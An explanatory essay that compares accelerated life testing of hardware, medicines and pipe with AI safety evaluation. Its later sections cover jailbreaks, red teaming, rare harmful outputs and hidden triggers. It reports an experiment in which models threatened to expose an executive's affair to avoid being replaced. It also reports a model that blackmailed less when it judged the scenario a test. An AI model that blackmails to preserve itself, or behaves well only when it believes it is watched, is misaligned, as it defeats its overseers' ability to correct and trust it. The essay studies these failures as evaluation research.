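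*Disk Failures in the Real World* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared the mean times to failure on manufacturers' data sheets with replacement records for about 100,000 drives at supercomputing sites and internet companies. The data sheets gave 1 million to 1.5 million hours, which corresponds to an annual failure rate of at most 0.88%. Annual replacement rates typically exceeded 1%, were commonly 2% to 4%, and reached 13% on some systems. They also rose steadily with age instead of staying low and flat until the drives were old.

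Manufacturers don't count every replaced drive as a failure. Schroeder and Gibson cite a report that manufacturers found nothing wrong with 43% of returned drives. Removing that share from a replacement rate of 3% would leave 1.7%, still about twice the highest data-sheet figure. The remaining gap could come from the test, harsher conditions in service, or rough handling, and researchers can't separate these causes using replacement logs. Schroeder and Gibson found little difference between expensive and cheap types of drive, which suggests that conditions at the site mattered more than the type.

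Newer drives last longer, but manufacturers have also raised the figures they advertise. They now quote a mean time between failures of 2.5 million hours for many data-centre drives, which would mean that 0.35% fail each year. The cloud storage company Backblaze reported an annual failure rate of 1.57% for 2024 across roughly 300,000 drives.

For temperature, the error was in the opposite direction, with the predicted effect larger than the one seen in service. If failures doubled with every 10°C, a drive at 45°C would fail about 2.8 times as often as one at 30°C. Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso (2007), in *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*, studied more than 100,000 drives at Google and found no such increase. Cooler drives generally failed more often than warmer ones, and only the hottest and the older drives showed the expected effect. El-Sayed and colleagues (2012), in *Temperature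 Management in Data Centers*, found more failures at higher temperatures, but below 50°C the increase was closer to linear than to the exponential increase predicted by the Arrhenius model.

These results are good evidence that an operator could run its drives somewhat warmer without a surge in failures, but weaker evidence about how heat affects the physical processes that cause failure. Nobody assigned drives to temperatures at random, so cool drives may have differed from warm ones in model, workload or position in the building. Also, if most failures come from parts that heat barely affects, perhaps the motors or moving heads, a chemical reaction elsewhere in the drive could still follow the Arrhenius model exactly.

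### What field records can hide

Meeker's other examples show how easily combined failure data can hide different causes. In one, military engineers had unexpected failures in a system that draws off air from jet engines, and the records of 2,256 engines did not fit a single line on a probability plot. When analysts separated the engines at one air base from the rest, the two groups had clearly different failure patterns. A fleet-wide average would have overstated reliability at that base and understated it at the others.

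Takata airbags were recalled because their inflators could rupture when the bag deployed. Doganaksoy, Meeker and Hahn (2021) report in *Achieving Product Reliability* that data analysis linked the problem to older airbags and to hot, humid regions. How a new airbag performs in a cool, dry place would be a poor guide to how one performs after years in the heat.

Meeker tracked 30 units of Device-G, an electrical product that was failing sooner than its designers expected. Of the 22 failures, 15 came from surges and 7 from wear. A laboratory that cycled the device on a steady power supply could have predicted the wear accurately and still missed the surge failures.

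Even a large set of records may contain little information about how products fail in old age. The US military had about 20,000 missiles of one type and had fired roughly 2,000 over the years. Three rocket motors failed catastrophically, all in older missiles. Each firing destroyed the motor, so it showed only whether the motor still worked at that age. The best estimate was that 46% of motors would fail by the age of 20, but Meeker gives a confidence interval from 2.3% to 99.99%. To narrow it, he combined the records with engineering knowledge about how quickly such failures usually increase with age. The revised estimate depends on an assumption about the failure mechanism, as extrapolation from an accelerated test does.

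### Batteries in the laboratory and on the road

Battery researchers usually test cells by repeatedly discharging them at a constant current and recharging them until they have lost a set share of their capacity. A car draws current in bursts as the driver accelerates and brakes, with long rests in between. *Dynamic Cycling Enhances Battery Lifetime* (Geslin et al., 2024) tested whether this difference matters by cycling 92 commercial lithium-ion cells over about two years, some at constant current and others at varying currents based partly on real driving.

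With the same average current and voltage limits, the varying patterns extended life by up to 38%, measured in equivalent full cycles (the total charge a cell delivered divided by its capacity). The standard test had therefore underestimated the life of these cells. The researchers' analysis suggested that slow variations in current and ageing that depends on elapsed time helped explain the difference. Because the study used one type of cell under controlled conditions, it isolates the effect of the current pattern well, but it does not show how large the effect would be for other batteries or for cars in changing weather.

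Laboratory cycling can also overestimate battery life because some ageing continues between uses. Suppose a battery loses 0.01% of its capacity with each full cycle and another 1.2% each year regardless of use. In a car that uses 80 full cycles a year, it would lose 2% a year and reach 80% capacity after 10 years. A laboratory running four cycles a day would reach the same point in 15 months, after about 1,850 cycles. Dividing those 1,850 cycles by 80 a year gives a predicted life of 23 years, more than twice the actual 10.

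Data from vehicles reflect both kinds of ageing as well as drivers' habits. Geotab, a fleet-tracking company, estimated in 2024 that electric car batteries lost an average of 1.8% of their capacity a year. In a larger analysis in early 2026, it estimated 2.3%, which it linked partly to greater use of high-power chargers. At a constant rate, the time to reach 80% capacity would fall from about 11 years to just under 9. Some of the change may come from a different mix of vehicles, but drivers' habits can shift while a battery is still in service. A laboratory test that perfectly matched the driving and charging of 2024 could therefore still have overestimated battery life.

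## Rules that limit how far a result may be extended

Standards bodies for LED lighting and plastic pipe, and regulators in medicine, publish limits on how far a manufacturer may extrapolate from its test results.

### LED lamps

An LED usually dims slowly instead of burning out, so manufacturers often define its life as the time until it gives 70% of its initial light, written L<sub>70</sub>. Under the industry's test method, LM-80, they measure light output at 55°C, 85°C and a third temperature of their choice, every 1,000 hours for at least 6,000 hours (about eight months). They then project L<sub>70</sub> using TM-21, a method the Illuminating Engineering Society (IES) published in 2011.

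Miller (2011), in *IES TM-21-11 Overview, History and Q&A Session*, sets out the steps. The analyst scales each LED's output to 1 at the start, averages all the LEDs, and ignores measurements from before 1,000 hours. For a 6,000-hour test, the analyst then fits the curve

Φ(t) = B exp(−αt),

where Φ is the average light output, α is the rate of decline and B is a constant. Setting Φ to 0.7 gives L<sub>70</sub> = ln(B/0.7)/α. Finally, the analyst applies a limit that depends on the number of LEDs tested.

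| LEDs tested | Longest projection allowed | Limit after 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 6 times the test | 36,000 hours |
| 10 to 19 | 5.5 times the test | 33,000 hours |
| Fewer than 10 | None | None |

In Miller's worked example, 20 LEDs ran for 6,000 hours at 55°C. The fit gave B = 1.023 and α = 1.042 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, so L<sub>70</sub> was 36,392 hours. The limit is six times the test duration, so the manufacturer may claim only "> 36,000 hours", or about four years of continuous light. At 85°C the fit gave 23,997 hours, which needs no adjustment because it is below the limit.

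TM-21 limits extrapolation in temperature even more strictly. For an LED that will run at 70°C, the analyst uses the Arrhenius model to interpolate between the 55°C and 85°C results, which gives a projected life of 29,277 hours. Manufacturers may not project life at temperatures above those they tested, and for LEDs that will run below the lowest test temperature, they must use the result from that test.

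The multiple of six came from an analysis of statistical uncertainty. The committee calculated a lower 90% confidence limit for L<sub>70</sub> with different sample sizes and measurement errors, and checked which multiples that limit would support. Six was acceptable with 20 LEDs and a measurement error of 0.4%, roughly the error the committee found when it surveyed laboratories. With an error of 1%, six was too large and the committee had to reduce the multiple to 4.1.

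This calculation assumes that the fitted curve describes the LED correctly, which the committee had reason to doubt. LEDs Magazine's *The elusive life of LEDs* (2011) reports that the committee examined more than 40 sets of data from four manufacturers and found that the trend often changed after 6,000 hours. In one of Miller's examples, the first 6,000 hours of data gave an L<sub>70</sub> of 60,000 hours, but data up to 10,000 hours gave only 30,000. The limit would have reduced the first claim to "> 36,000 hours", which is closer but still too high. In another example, data from a longer period raised the estimate from 30,000 hours to more than 60,000.

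The limit also applies only to the LEDs. When TM-21 appeared, the U.S. Department of Energy's *SSL Postings* warned that a lamp's driver (its power supply), optics or housing may fail while the LEDs still work.

Some manufacturers exceeded the limit. IEC Insights (2020), a magazine for electrical contractors, complained that reputable companies felt they had to "play the same statistical games" as their competitors. The IES revised TM-21 in 2021 to cover other kinds of light output. *Projecting Long-Term Luminous, Photon, and Radiant Flux Maintenance of LED Light Sources* (2022) explains that the revision also lets analysts interpolate between drive currents.

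### Plastic pipe

*Plastics piping and ducting systems* (ISO 9080, 2012) is the international standard for predicting a pipe material's long-term strength under pressure. It allows results to be extended further in time when the manufacturer has also tested the pipe at temperatures well above those in service. ISO confirmed the standard as current in October 2023.

It deals mainly with the "knee", the point where strength starts to fall faster with time, as it did in the gas pipe described earlier when slit failures replaced ductile ones. The knee comes sooner at higher temperatures. If hot samples show no knee by the end of a test, cooler pipe at the same stress should not reach one until much later.

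Suppose the cracking that causes slits has an activation energy of 0.8 eV, and samples last 10,000 hours without a knee. The Arrhenius formula then gives these results for service at 20°C.

| Test temperature | Acceleration factor | Time without a knee at 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| 40°C | 7.6 | 8.6 years |
| 60°C | 45 | 51 years |
| 80°C | 217 | 248 years |

A test of little more than a year could support a 50-year claim if it ran at 60°C, but not at 40°C. If the activation energy were only 0.6 eV, the 60°C test would support 20 years. Standards bodies that publish fixed factors therefore need to choose cautious ones. ISO has separate factors for polyolefins (which include polyethylene), plastics based on vinyl chloride, and other polymers. A mandatory annex covers automatic detection of a knee, so an analyst cannot draw one straight line through both kinds of failure.

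### Medicines

Drug companies store samples at the temperature on the label and at a higher one. They base the shelf life on the samples kept at the labelled temperature, and results from the hotter samples help determine how far they may extend it. They may not simply multiply the time in the hot chamber by an acceleration factor to get the shelf life.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies, has just revised these rules. It issued a draft in April 2025 and, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, published the final version with several changes on 26 November 2026. Regulators can now put it into effect. The limits below come from the draft, which the US Food and Drug Administration released as *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025). They apply to synthetic drugs. "Real-time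 data" means data from storage at the labelled temperature.

| Result of the tests | Room-temperature storage | Refrigerated storage |
|---|---|---|
| Little change or variation, hot or in real time | Twice the real-time data, at most 12 months more | 1.5 times, at most 6 months more |
| Some change or variation, with statistical analysis | Twice, at most 12 months more | 1.5 times, at most 6 months more |
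| Some change or variation, no statistical analysis | 1.5 times, at most 6 months more | At most 3 months more |
| Significant change in the hot test | At most 3 or 6 months more if samples at an intermediate temperature hold up, otherwise none | Generally none |

A tablet with 12 months of good real-time data could have a shelf life of 24 months. With 24 months of data, the limit would be 36 months rather than the 48 that doubling would give, because the shelf life can extend at most 12 months beyond the data. A significant change includes a 5% change in the measured amount of the drug or too much of a breakdown product.

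The draft limited extrapolation because real-time data can confirm the assumed pattern of change only for the period they cover. After that, "no such internal check is possible". The draft was stricter about biological products such as vaccines, whose potency may not decline at a steady rate, and generally advised against extrapolating for them. For synthetic drugs, companies could seek to go beyond the limits with more elaborate modelling.

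Drug companies can also accept a short extrapolation more easily than most manufacturers, because they can launch a medicine with a two-year shelf life and lengthen it as they collect more data. A gas company has no similar option, since replacing buried pipe every two years is impractical.

### Why chip makers use larger factors

Chip makers routinely use acceleration factors above Evans's limit of about 10. The table shows how much life 6,000 hours of testing would represent under each approach.

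| Approach | Multiple | Life represented by 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| ICH draft, best case | 2 | 1.4 years |
| TM-21 | 6 | 4.1 years |
| Evans's figure | 10 | 6.8 years |
| Analog Devices, 125°C to 55°C | 77 | 53 years |

These multiples cover two kinds of extrapolation. Under the ICH draft and TM-21, manufacturers extend a trend in time without changing the temperature. Evans and Analog Devices convert time at one stress into time at another. A large multiple is riskier when the trend is only extended in time, because nobody has seen what happens later in the product's life. A hot test may take the product through that later stage, provided heat speeds up the right mechanism.

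Chip makers also often know more than LED makers about the failure mechanisms they are accelerating. They can extrapolate to use conditions separately for each mechanism, as JEP122 recommends, using an activation energy measured on similar parts. An LED's light output is affected by changes in both the diode and the materials around it, so a single curve has to describe their combined effect.

The size of an acceleration factor also matters less than how far it exceeds the factor the manufacturer needs. In Blish and Durrant's humidity example, the calculated factor was about 81,400. Showing ten years of life with a 100-hour test requires a factor of only 876, so the claim would hold even if the calculated factor were 90 times too high. In contrast, a 1,000-hour test at Analog Devices' factor of 77 represents 8.8 years, so a company promising eight years would have almost no margin.

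When a test combines stresses, errors in the assumed values multiply and can quickly use up a margin. Suppose a chip maker tests at 125°C and also raises the voltage by 20%, and life falls with the tenth power of voltage. If the two effects are independent, the acceleration factor is 77 for temperature times 1.2<sup>10</sup> for voltage, or about 480. If the activation energy is 0.6 eV instead of 0.7 and the power is 8, the factor is only about 180.

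The difference between the industries is therefore partly justified. A factor of 77 is reasonable for a mechanism that a chip maker has identified in failed parts and measured at several temperatures, especially if the company needs only a fraction of that acceleration. The same factor is much harder to defend for a whole device with an assumed activation energy of 0.7 eV. No margin protects against a mechanism that the test never produced. Chip makers also have a commercial reason to prefer large factors, because at a factor of 10, testing a ten-year claim would take a year.

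### Practices that support a claim

Whatever the limit, engineers can design a test so that the extrapolated result depends less on assumptions. Escobar and Meeker advise raising the stresses that cause failures in service and keeping the extrapolation as short as possible.

**Tests should cover several stress levels, including one near use conditions.** If a product will run at 55°C and is tested in ovens at 105°C and 125°C, the extrapolation on the 1/T scale is three times as long as the range tested. Adding an oven at 85°C makes the extrapolation slightly shorter than the new range. The cooler oven needs more units because a smaller share of them will fail. If each unit has a 5% chance of failing during the test, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of producing no failures, compared with less than 1% for a group of 100.

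**Engineers should open the failed units at every stress level**, since the failure mechanism may change between levels. To have a 95% chance of finding a mechanism that causes one failure in ten, they need to open 29 units. If the product is not yet on sale, they can compare the damage with damage in older versions that customers have returned.

Evans recommended varying the assumptions to see how much the result changes, and Miller's LED data show why this is useful. The 20 LEDs at 55°C were slightly brighter than new until 3,000 hours and had lost 4% of their light by 6,000. The fit to all six measurements from 1,000 hours onwards gave an L<sub>70</sub> of 36,392 hours. Leaving out the first two, when the LEDs had not yet begun to dim, reduces L<sub>70</sub> to about 27,100 hours. Leaving out the third as well raises it to about 37,600. An official claim of "> 36,000 hours" therefore depends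 heavily on which measurements are included, even though the analyst followed the method correctly.

A sensitivity analysis should also cover inputs that the test did not measure, such as an activation energy taken from a handbook.

**Testing should continue after the product goes on sale.** The FDA draft tells companies that extend a shelf life beyond their real-time data to continue the original studies after approval and to act if the trend changes. LED makers could do the same. An LED left on day and night in a laboratory reaches 36,000 hours in about four years, while a lamp used eight hours a day takes more than 12. The laboratory would therefore have years to correct a wrong claim before most customers noticed their lamps dimming. However, testing LEDs that are always on would not detect damage from repeated switching.

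## Whether an AI evaluation can have an acceleration factor

Software does not corrode or wear out, so a test cannot age an AI model faster, but it can make the model fail more often. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Yili Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to do this. Testers can run the system more, as when a self-driving car covers 200 miles a day instead of 20. They can give it harder inputs, such as photographs of identical twins for a face-recognition program. They can also put it in conditions that its training data did not cover. The key step, according to the paper, is to model the acceleration factor to connect the test results to normal use.

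Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend the same three methods for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. They would use accelerated tests to learn how performance degrades and whether safeguards detect and contain failures. They would estimate failure rates mainly from deployment records.

The natural unit for an AI model is a query or a task instead of an hour. An acceleration factor would then be the failure rate per query in the test divided by the rate in deployment. If a model failed once in 200 test queries and the factor were 5,000, it should fail once in a million queries from real users.

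### Oversampling dangerous traffic

Engineers already make this kind of conversion for self-driving cars. In the United States, vehicles travel about half a million miles for each crash that police record and 99 million for each fatal one, so ordinary road tests produce few crashes to study. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, simulated other drivers cutting in front of an automated car, and made dangerous cut-ins far more common than they are on the road. To correct for this, they gave each simulated encounter x a weight,

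weight = f(x) / f*(x),

where f(x) is the probability of the encounter in normal traffic and f*(x) is its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all the crashes, divided by the number of simulations. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose a dangerous encounter occurs once in a million ordinary trips, and testers include it once in every 100 test trips. Each crash in that encounter then gets a weight of (1/1,000,000) / (1/100) = 1/10,000. In 100,000 test trips, the car meets the encounter about 1,000 times and crashes in 50 of them. Those crashes count as 50/10,000 = 0.005 of a crash, so the encounter causes an estimated 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> crashes per ordinary trip, or one in 20 million. Without oversampling, the testers would need about a billion trips to see 50 such crashes.

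The other 99% of the test trips are ordinary and have a weight of about 1.01. A crash on one of them would add 200 times as much to the estimate as the other 50 crashes combined.

The method requires a known distribution of natural conditions. If the encounter actually occurs once in 500,000 trips, its contribution to the crash rate is twice the estimate. A wrong activation energy can cause a larger error because it appears in an exponent, while the frequency only multiplies the result. The test must also include every kind of encounter that could cause a crash in normal traffic, because weighting the results cannot account for encounters that were never tested.

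When both conditions hold, the conversion is sounder than most extrapolations from oven tests. Each dangerous cut-in could happen on the road, and the car responds to it as it would there. The testers have changed only how often cut-ins happen, much as a laboratory runs a washing machine 16 times a day.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the natural distribution from about 174,000 recorded lane changes in which the gap to the car in front was closing. Estimating the crash rate to within 20%, at 80% confidence, would have taken 47 million miles of simulated natural driving. The accelerated test took about 4,000 miles, an acceleration factor of nearly 12,000.

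Reweighting accounts for only part of such acceleration factors. For near misses the factor was about 2,800, but reweighting cut the number of simulated lane changes only 16-fold, from 5,900 to 364. The remaining factor of about 170 came from leaving out the uneventful miles between lane changes.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, extended the approach to continuous traffic. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and make a hostile move at selected moments. The car under test crashed in 0.32% of these simulations, compared with 0.000016% in natural traffic, but the weighted crash rate agreed with the natural one. The number of tests needed fell about 2,100-fold, from 190 million to 91,000. This reduction was only about a tenth of the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency, because the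 weights varied widely from crash to crash and made the average less precise.

The researchers also ran 234 million simulations of natural traffic to check the result. These served the same purpose as Sandia's room-temperature rubber samples but did not require a 23-year wait. The check was worthwhile because another way of training the simulated drivers had given a weighted crash rate that was too low.

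Both estimates depend on the accuracy of the traffic model. A car in a city where drivers leave smaller gaps would need different weights. Simulated results may also not hold for a real vehicle. In one experiment that Hong and colleagues cite, 93.3% of the tests that were safe in simulation were also safe on a track, but only 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

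### Reweighting a language model's answers

A language model usually picks each word at random according to probabilities it calculates, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

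One method estimates the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives such answers more often. It samples answers from the altered model and weights each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answers.

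These weights are more reliable than those for traffic, because testers can compute the exact probability of every answer under both versions of the model. But they account only for the randomness in the answers. To estimate a failure rate in deployment, testers would also need the probability that users ask each question, including each way of wording it. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

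### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller test

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict which behaviours would appear at the larger scale. For each test query, the researchers measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. Even when no answer in the test shows the behaviour, some queries are more likely to produce it than others.

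They converted each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and used a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest score among n queries rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

In terms of p, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, that fraction is two-thirds.

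| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

The forecast, like an Arrhenius extrapolation, is sensitive to its last few data points. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 1 in 32,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 340.

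The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Its forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time. The average error across all settings was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large.

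As with hardware lifetimes, the choice of distribution mattered a great deal. For comparison with the line fitted to the ten highest scores, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, and the line in 34%. When they forecast how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, the line was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 or more.

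The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and that the test is large enough to show the shape of the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their requests in response to the model. Their largest simulated deployments had hundreds of thousands of queries, so a forecast for billions would depend on the line staying straight well beyond the range they checked.

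### The four premises under harsher tests

Reweighting and tail forecasts change how many times each situation occurs, but not how severe it is. Many safety tests make situations more severe by using hostile prompts, contrived emergencies or weakened safeguards. Converting their results into a failure rate would require the same four premises as an accelerated life test.

**The same cause must operate under stress and in use.** A model might reveal a password after an elaborate jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safeguards) and also when an ordinary user asks an ambiguous question. The failure mode is the same, but the first failure may come from a weakness in the model's training to refuse and the second from a misunderstanding. Reliability engineers would open the failed units to find the cause. AI researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but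 Pan and colleagues warn that this text may not reflect the process that produced the conclusion. They also say the field still needs a standard classification of AI failures. Chip makers have had one for chip failures for years in JEP122, which also gives activation energies.

**Testers must know how the failure rate depends on the stress.** Every laboratory can measure an oven's temperature on the same scale, but there is no agreed scale for how hard a prompt pushes a model. Image classifiers come closer to having one, because testers can measure how much they have altered the pixels. But an attacker calculates the alteration to cause a mistake, and ordinary photographs don't contain a weaker version of it. Extrapolating to zero alteration therefore would not give the error rate for photographs taken in fog.

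Pan and colleagues cite a study that offers a more promising scale. In it, researchers put language models under pressure in long conversations. Abrupt changes of meaning between turns sharply raised the chance that the model would soon contradict itself. The researchers analysed the results with accelerated failure time models, which engineers use for hardware. To convert such a result to use conditions, testers would still need to know how abruptly ordinary conversations change and whether ordinary contradictions have the same cause.

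**The relation must hold all the way to deployment.** A model may behave well until it meets some trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly this can mislead testers who see only a model's outputs. If a fraction ε of test queries and a larger fraction δ of deployment queries contain the trigger, the average error in the estimated harm rate after m random test queries is at least

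(δL/4) × (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>,

where L is the extra harm per query when the trigger is present. The average is over two equally likely models, one safe and one that fails on the trigger.

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test queries and 20% of deployment queries, and always causes harm in the unsafe model. After 10,000 test queries, there is a 90% chance that the trigger has not appeared, and until it does, the safe and unsafe models look identical. Any estimate of the harm rate will be wrong by at least 4.5 percentage points on average. Testers would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger.

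These are worst-case results, and they do not show that real models have such triggers. Testers can also do much better when they know what to look for. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in its tests but belongs to someone in a snowy region. An engineer who thinks of snow can test the car in it. Triggers that nobody has thought of are harder to find, and examining the inside of the model only partly solves this problem. The calculation for that method assumes the evaluator can use samples from deployment, which testers usually lack before release.

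**The test must represent the system and the conditions in use.** This is easier with software in one respect, because every copy of a model is identical, while early compressors may differ from those off the production line. But developers change the instructions, tools and permissions around a model, and Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever a change affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

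Users make extrapolation harder because, unlike heat acting on a chip, they can search for weaknesses. People who want a harmful answer will try one wording after another and share whatever works, so the failure rate in deployment may rise after release even if the model stays the same.

Unlike a rubber seal, a model may also be able to distinguish a test from deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a system adapts to being evaluated, passing a finite set of behavioural tests does not establish that it is aligned.

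Testers could in principle measure an acceleration factor directly, without a theory, by comparing failure rates in tests and in deployment for many earlier models. They would need deployment records that include how much each system was used. Pan and colleagues show why with data on how often test vehicles in California dropped out of self-driving mode. Waymo's cars did so 224 times in two years and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per mile was seven times higher. Public collections of AI incidents usually don't include how much the systems were used, so engineers can use them to classify failures but not to calculate a failure rate.

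### Adversarial testing as a form of HALT

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. Like HALT, it can expose a weakness quickly without showing how often the weakness would matter. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated red teaming reveals extreme failures by concentrating on prompts that succeed, but that it gives no estimate of how probable those failures are. Zhao and colleagues had the same objection to testing cars only in the worst cases an engineer could devise.

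Eshra and colleagues try to recover the probability by approaching the failure in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme answers, and create variations whose answers are at least as extreme. If each stage keeps the top 10%, an answer as extreme as those left after four stages has a probability of 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000. They used this method to estimate how often 12 models would produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

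Those probabilities apply to random prompts generated with the help of another language model, and changing that model changed the results. The researchers therefore describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

A high success rate in red teaming can also be uninformative, just as a HALT severe enough to break every part is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to calculate how informative a result is. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the attack still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but instead succeeds against 85% of safe ones, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

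The usual objection to HALT is that it leads engineers to fix faults no customer would ever meet. This objection is weaker for AI because some users try to make a model fail, whereas the owners of Nelson's television transformers had no reason to try to make them fail. Once someone publishes a prompt that no ordinary user would write, it can spread to thousands of people. Developers therefore have good reason to fix a fault that is rare in normal use if attackers would benefit from it.

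A repair may be harder to confirm in an AI model than in hardware. An engineer who strengthens a solder joint can expect it to resist other kinds of vibration. A model retrained to refuse one attack may have learned only to recognise that attack, so Kaur requires evidence that its robustness extends beyond the prompts in the test.

### Replacing acceleration with volume

AI testers may not need an acceleration factor. Engineers stress hardware because they have few units and little time. AI testers can run as many identical copies of a model in parallel as the developer can afford, and they can replay a situation thousands of times from the same starting point. They could therefore test the model under ordinary conditions until even rare failures appeared.

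This works well for moderately rare failures. Kaur calculates how many independent prompts are needed when none produces harm. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without producing harm. Demonstrating 99% reliability in hardware with 95% confidence takes the same number of tests. Distinguishing a harmful model from one with half its harm rate can take more prompts. The table extends the calculation to lower harm rates.

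| Harm rate to rule out | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | Prompts for a clean result to favour half that rate by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |

Few hardware makers could test 300,000 units, but an AI developer can run 300,000 short queries. Long tasks that take an agent hours are much more expensive to repeat. At a billion queries a day, however, a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 10,000 harmful answers daily, and ruling out a rate of one harmful answer a day would take about 3 billion prompts.

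The prompts must also be independent. Replaying one request 10,000 times measures the risk of that request very precisely but provides little information about a different one. More samples also cannot make up for situations missing from the test. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves that if two systems behave identically on every kind of input in a test, no number of samples will distinguish them, even if one is harmful on other inputs.

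Repetition has a similar limit if a model recognises that it is being tested. Kaur points out that when one decision about how to behave under test governs all the answers, the answers together can give no more information than that decision does. A hundred thousand good answers may then show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

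## How well AI test results have predicted behaviour in deployment

To check whether its tests predict a model's behaviour in deployment, a developer can forecast a failure rate from them, release the model and compare the forecast with the actual rate. Few developers have published such a comparison. Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers change one feature of a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

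### Contrived high-pressure scenarios

In the best-known of these experiments, the Anthropic study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), 16 models from several developers were given control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers knew of no deployed model that had done anything similar.

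The pressure could have revealed a tendency that would also appear in deployment, or created one that would not. To find the cause, the researchers removed parts of the scenario. Some models still misbehaved when they faced only a threat of replacement, or only a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's new plans. They almost never did when both were removed. Few deployed models will read that they are about to be replaced, but conflicting goals are common in office work, so deployed models could face at least one of the two causes.

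Critics object that the scenario left the model few options besides blackmailing the executive or accepting replacement. It also placed the affair and the deadline so close together that a model might treat them as the start of a story. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged both problems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises research on AI scheming more generally for relying on anecdotes and too readily attributing human traits to models.

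*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a robot benchmark, offers some evidence on how much the lack of a safe option matters. It gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which a harmless instruction becomes dangerous because of something in the scene. In one, the user asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Ten of the tasks also had a version with a safe way to finish, such as a clear strip of worktop. When models controlled the robot step by step, they acted unsafely in 25% of episodes even when a safe option was available, and in 40% when it was not, which is 1.6 times as often. The ratio may be different for blackmail, which requires a model to do something nobody asked for.

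A model acting out a story can still do harm if it has access to real email, which is the usual reply to the objection about stories. But we can't tell from this how often such harm would occur, because the experiment measured how often models resort to blackmail in such a situation, not how often deployed models would meet one. If only one email assistant in ten million ever did, it would hardly matter whether the blackmail rate was 80% or 96%.

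### Models that suspect a test

An implausible emergency can also hide a fault, because the model may recognise the test and behave well. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test.

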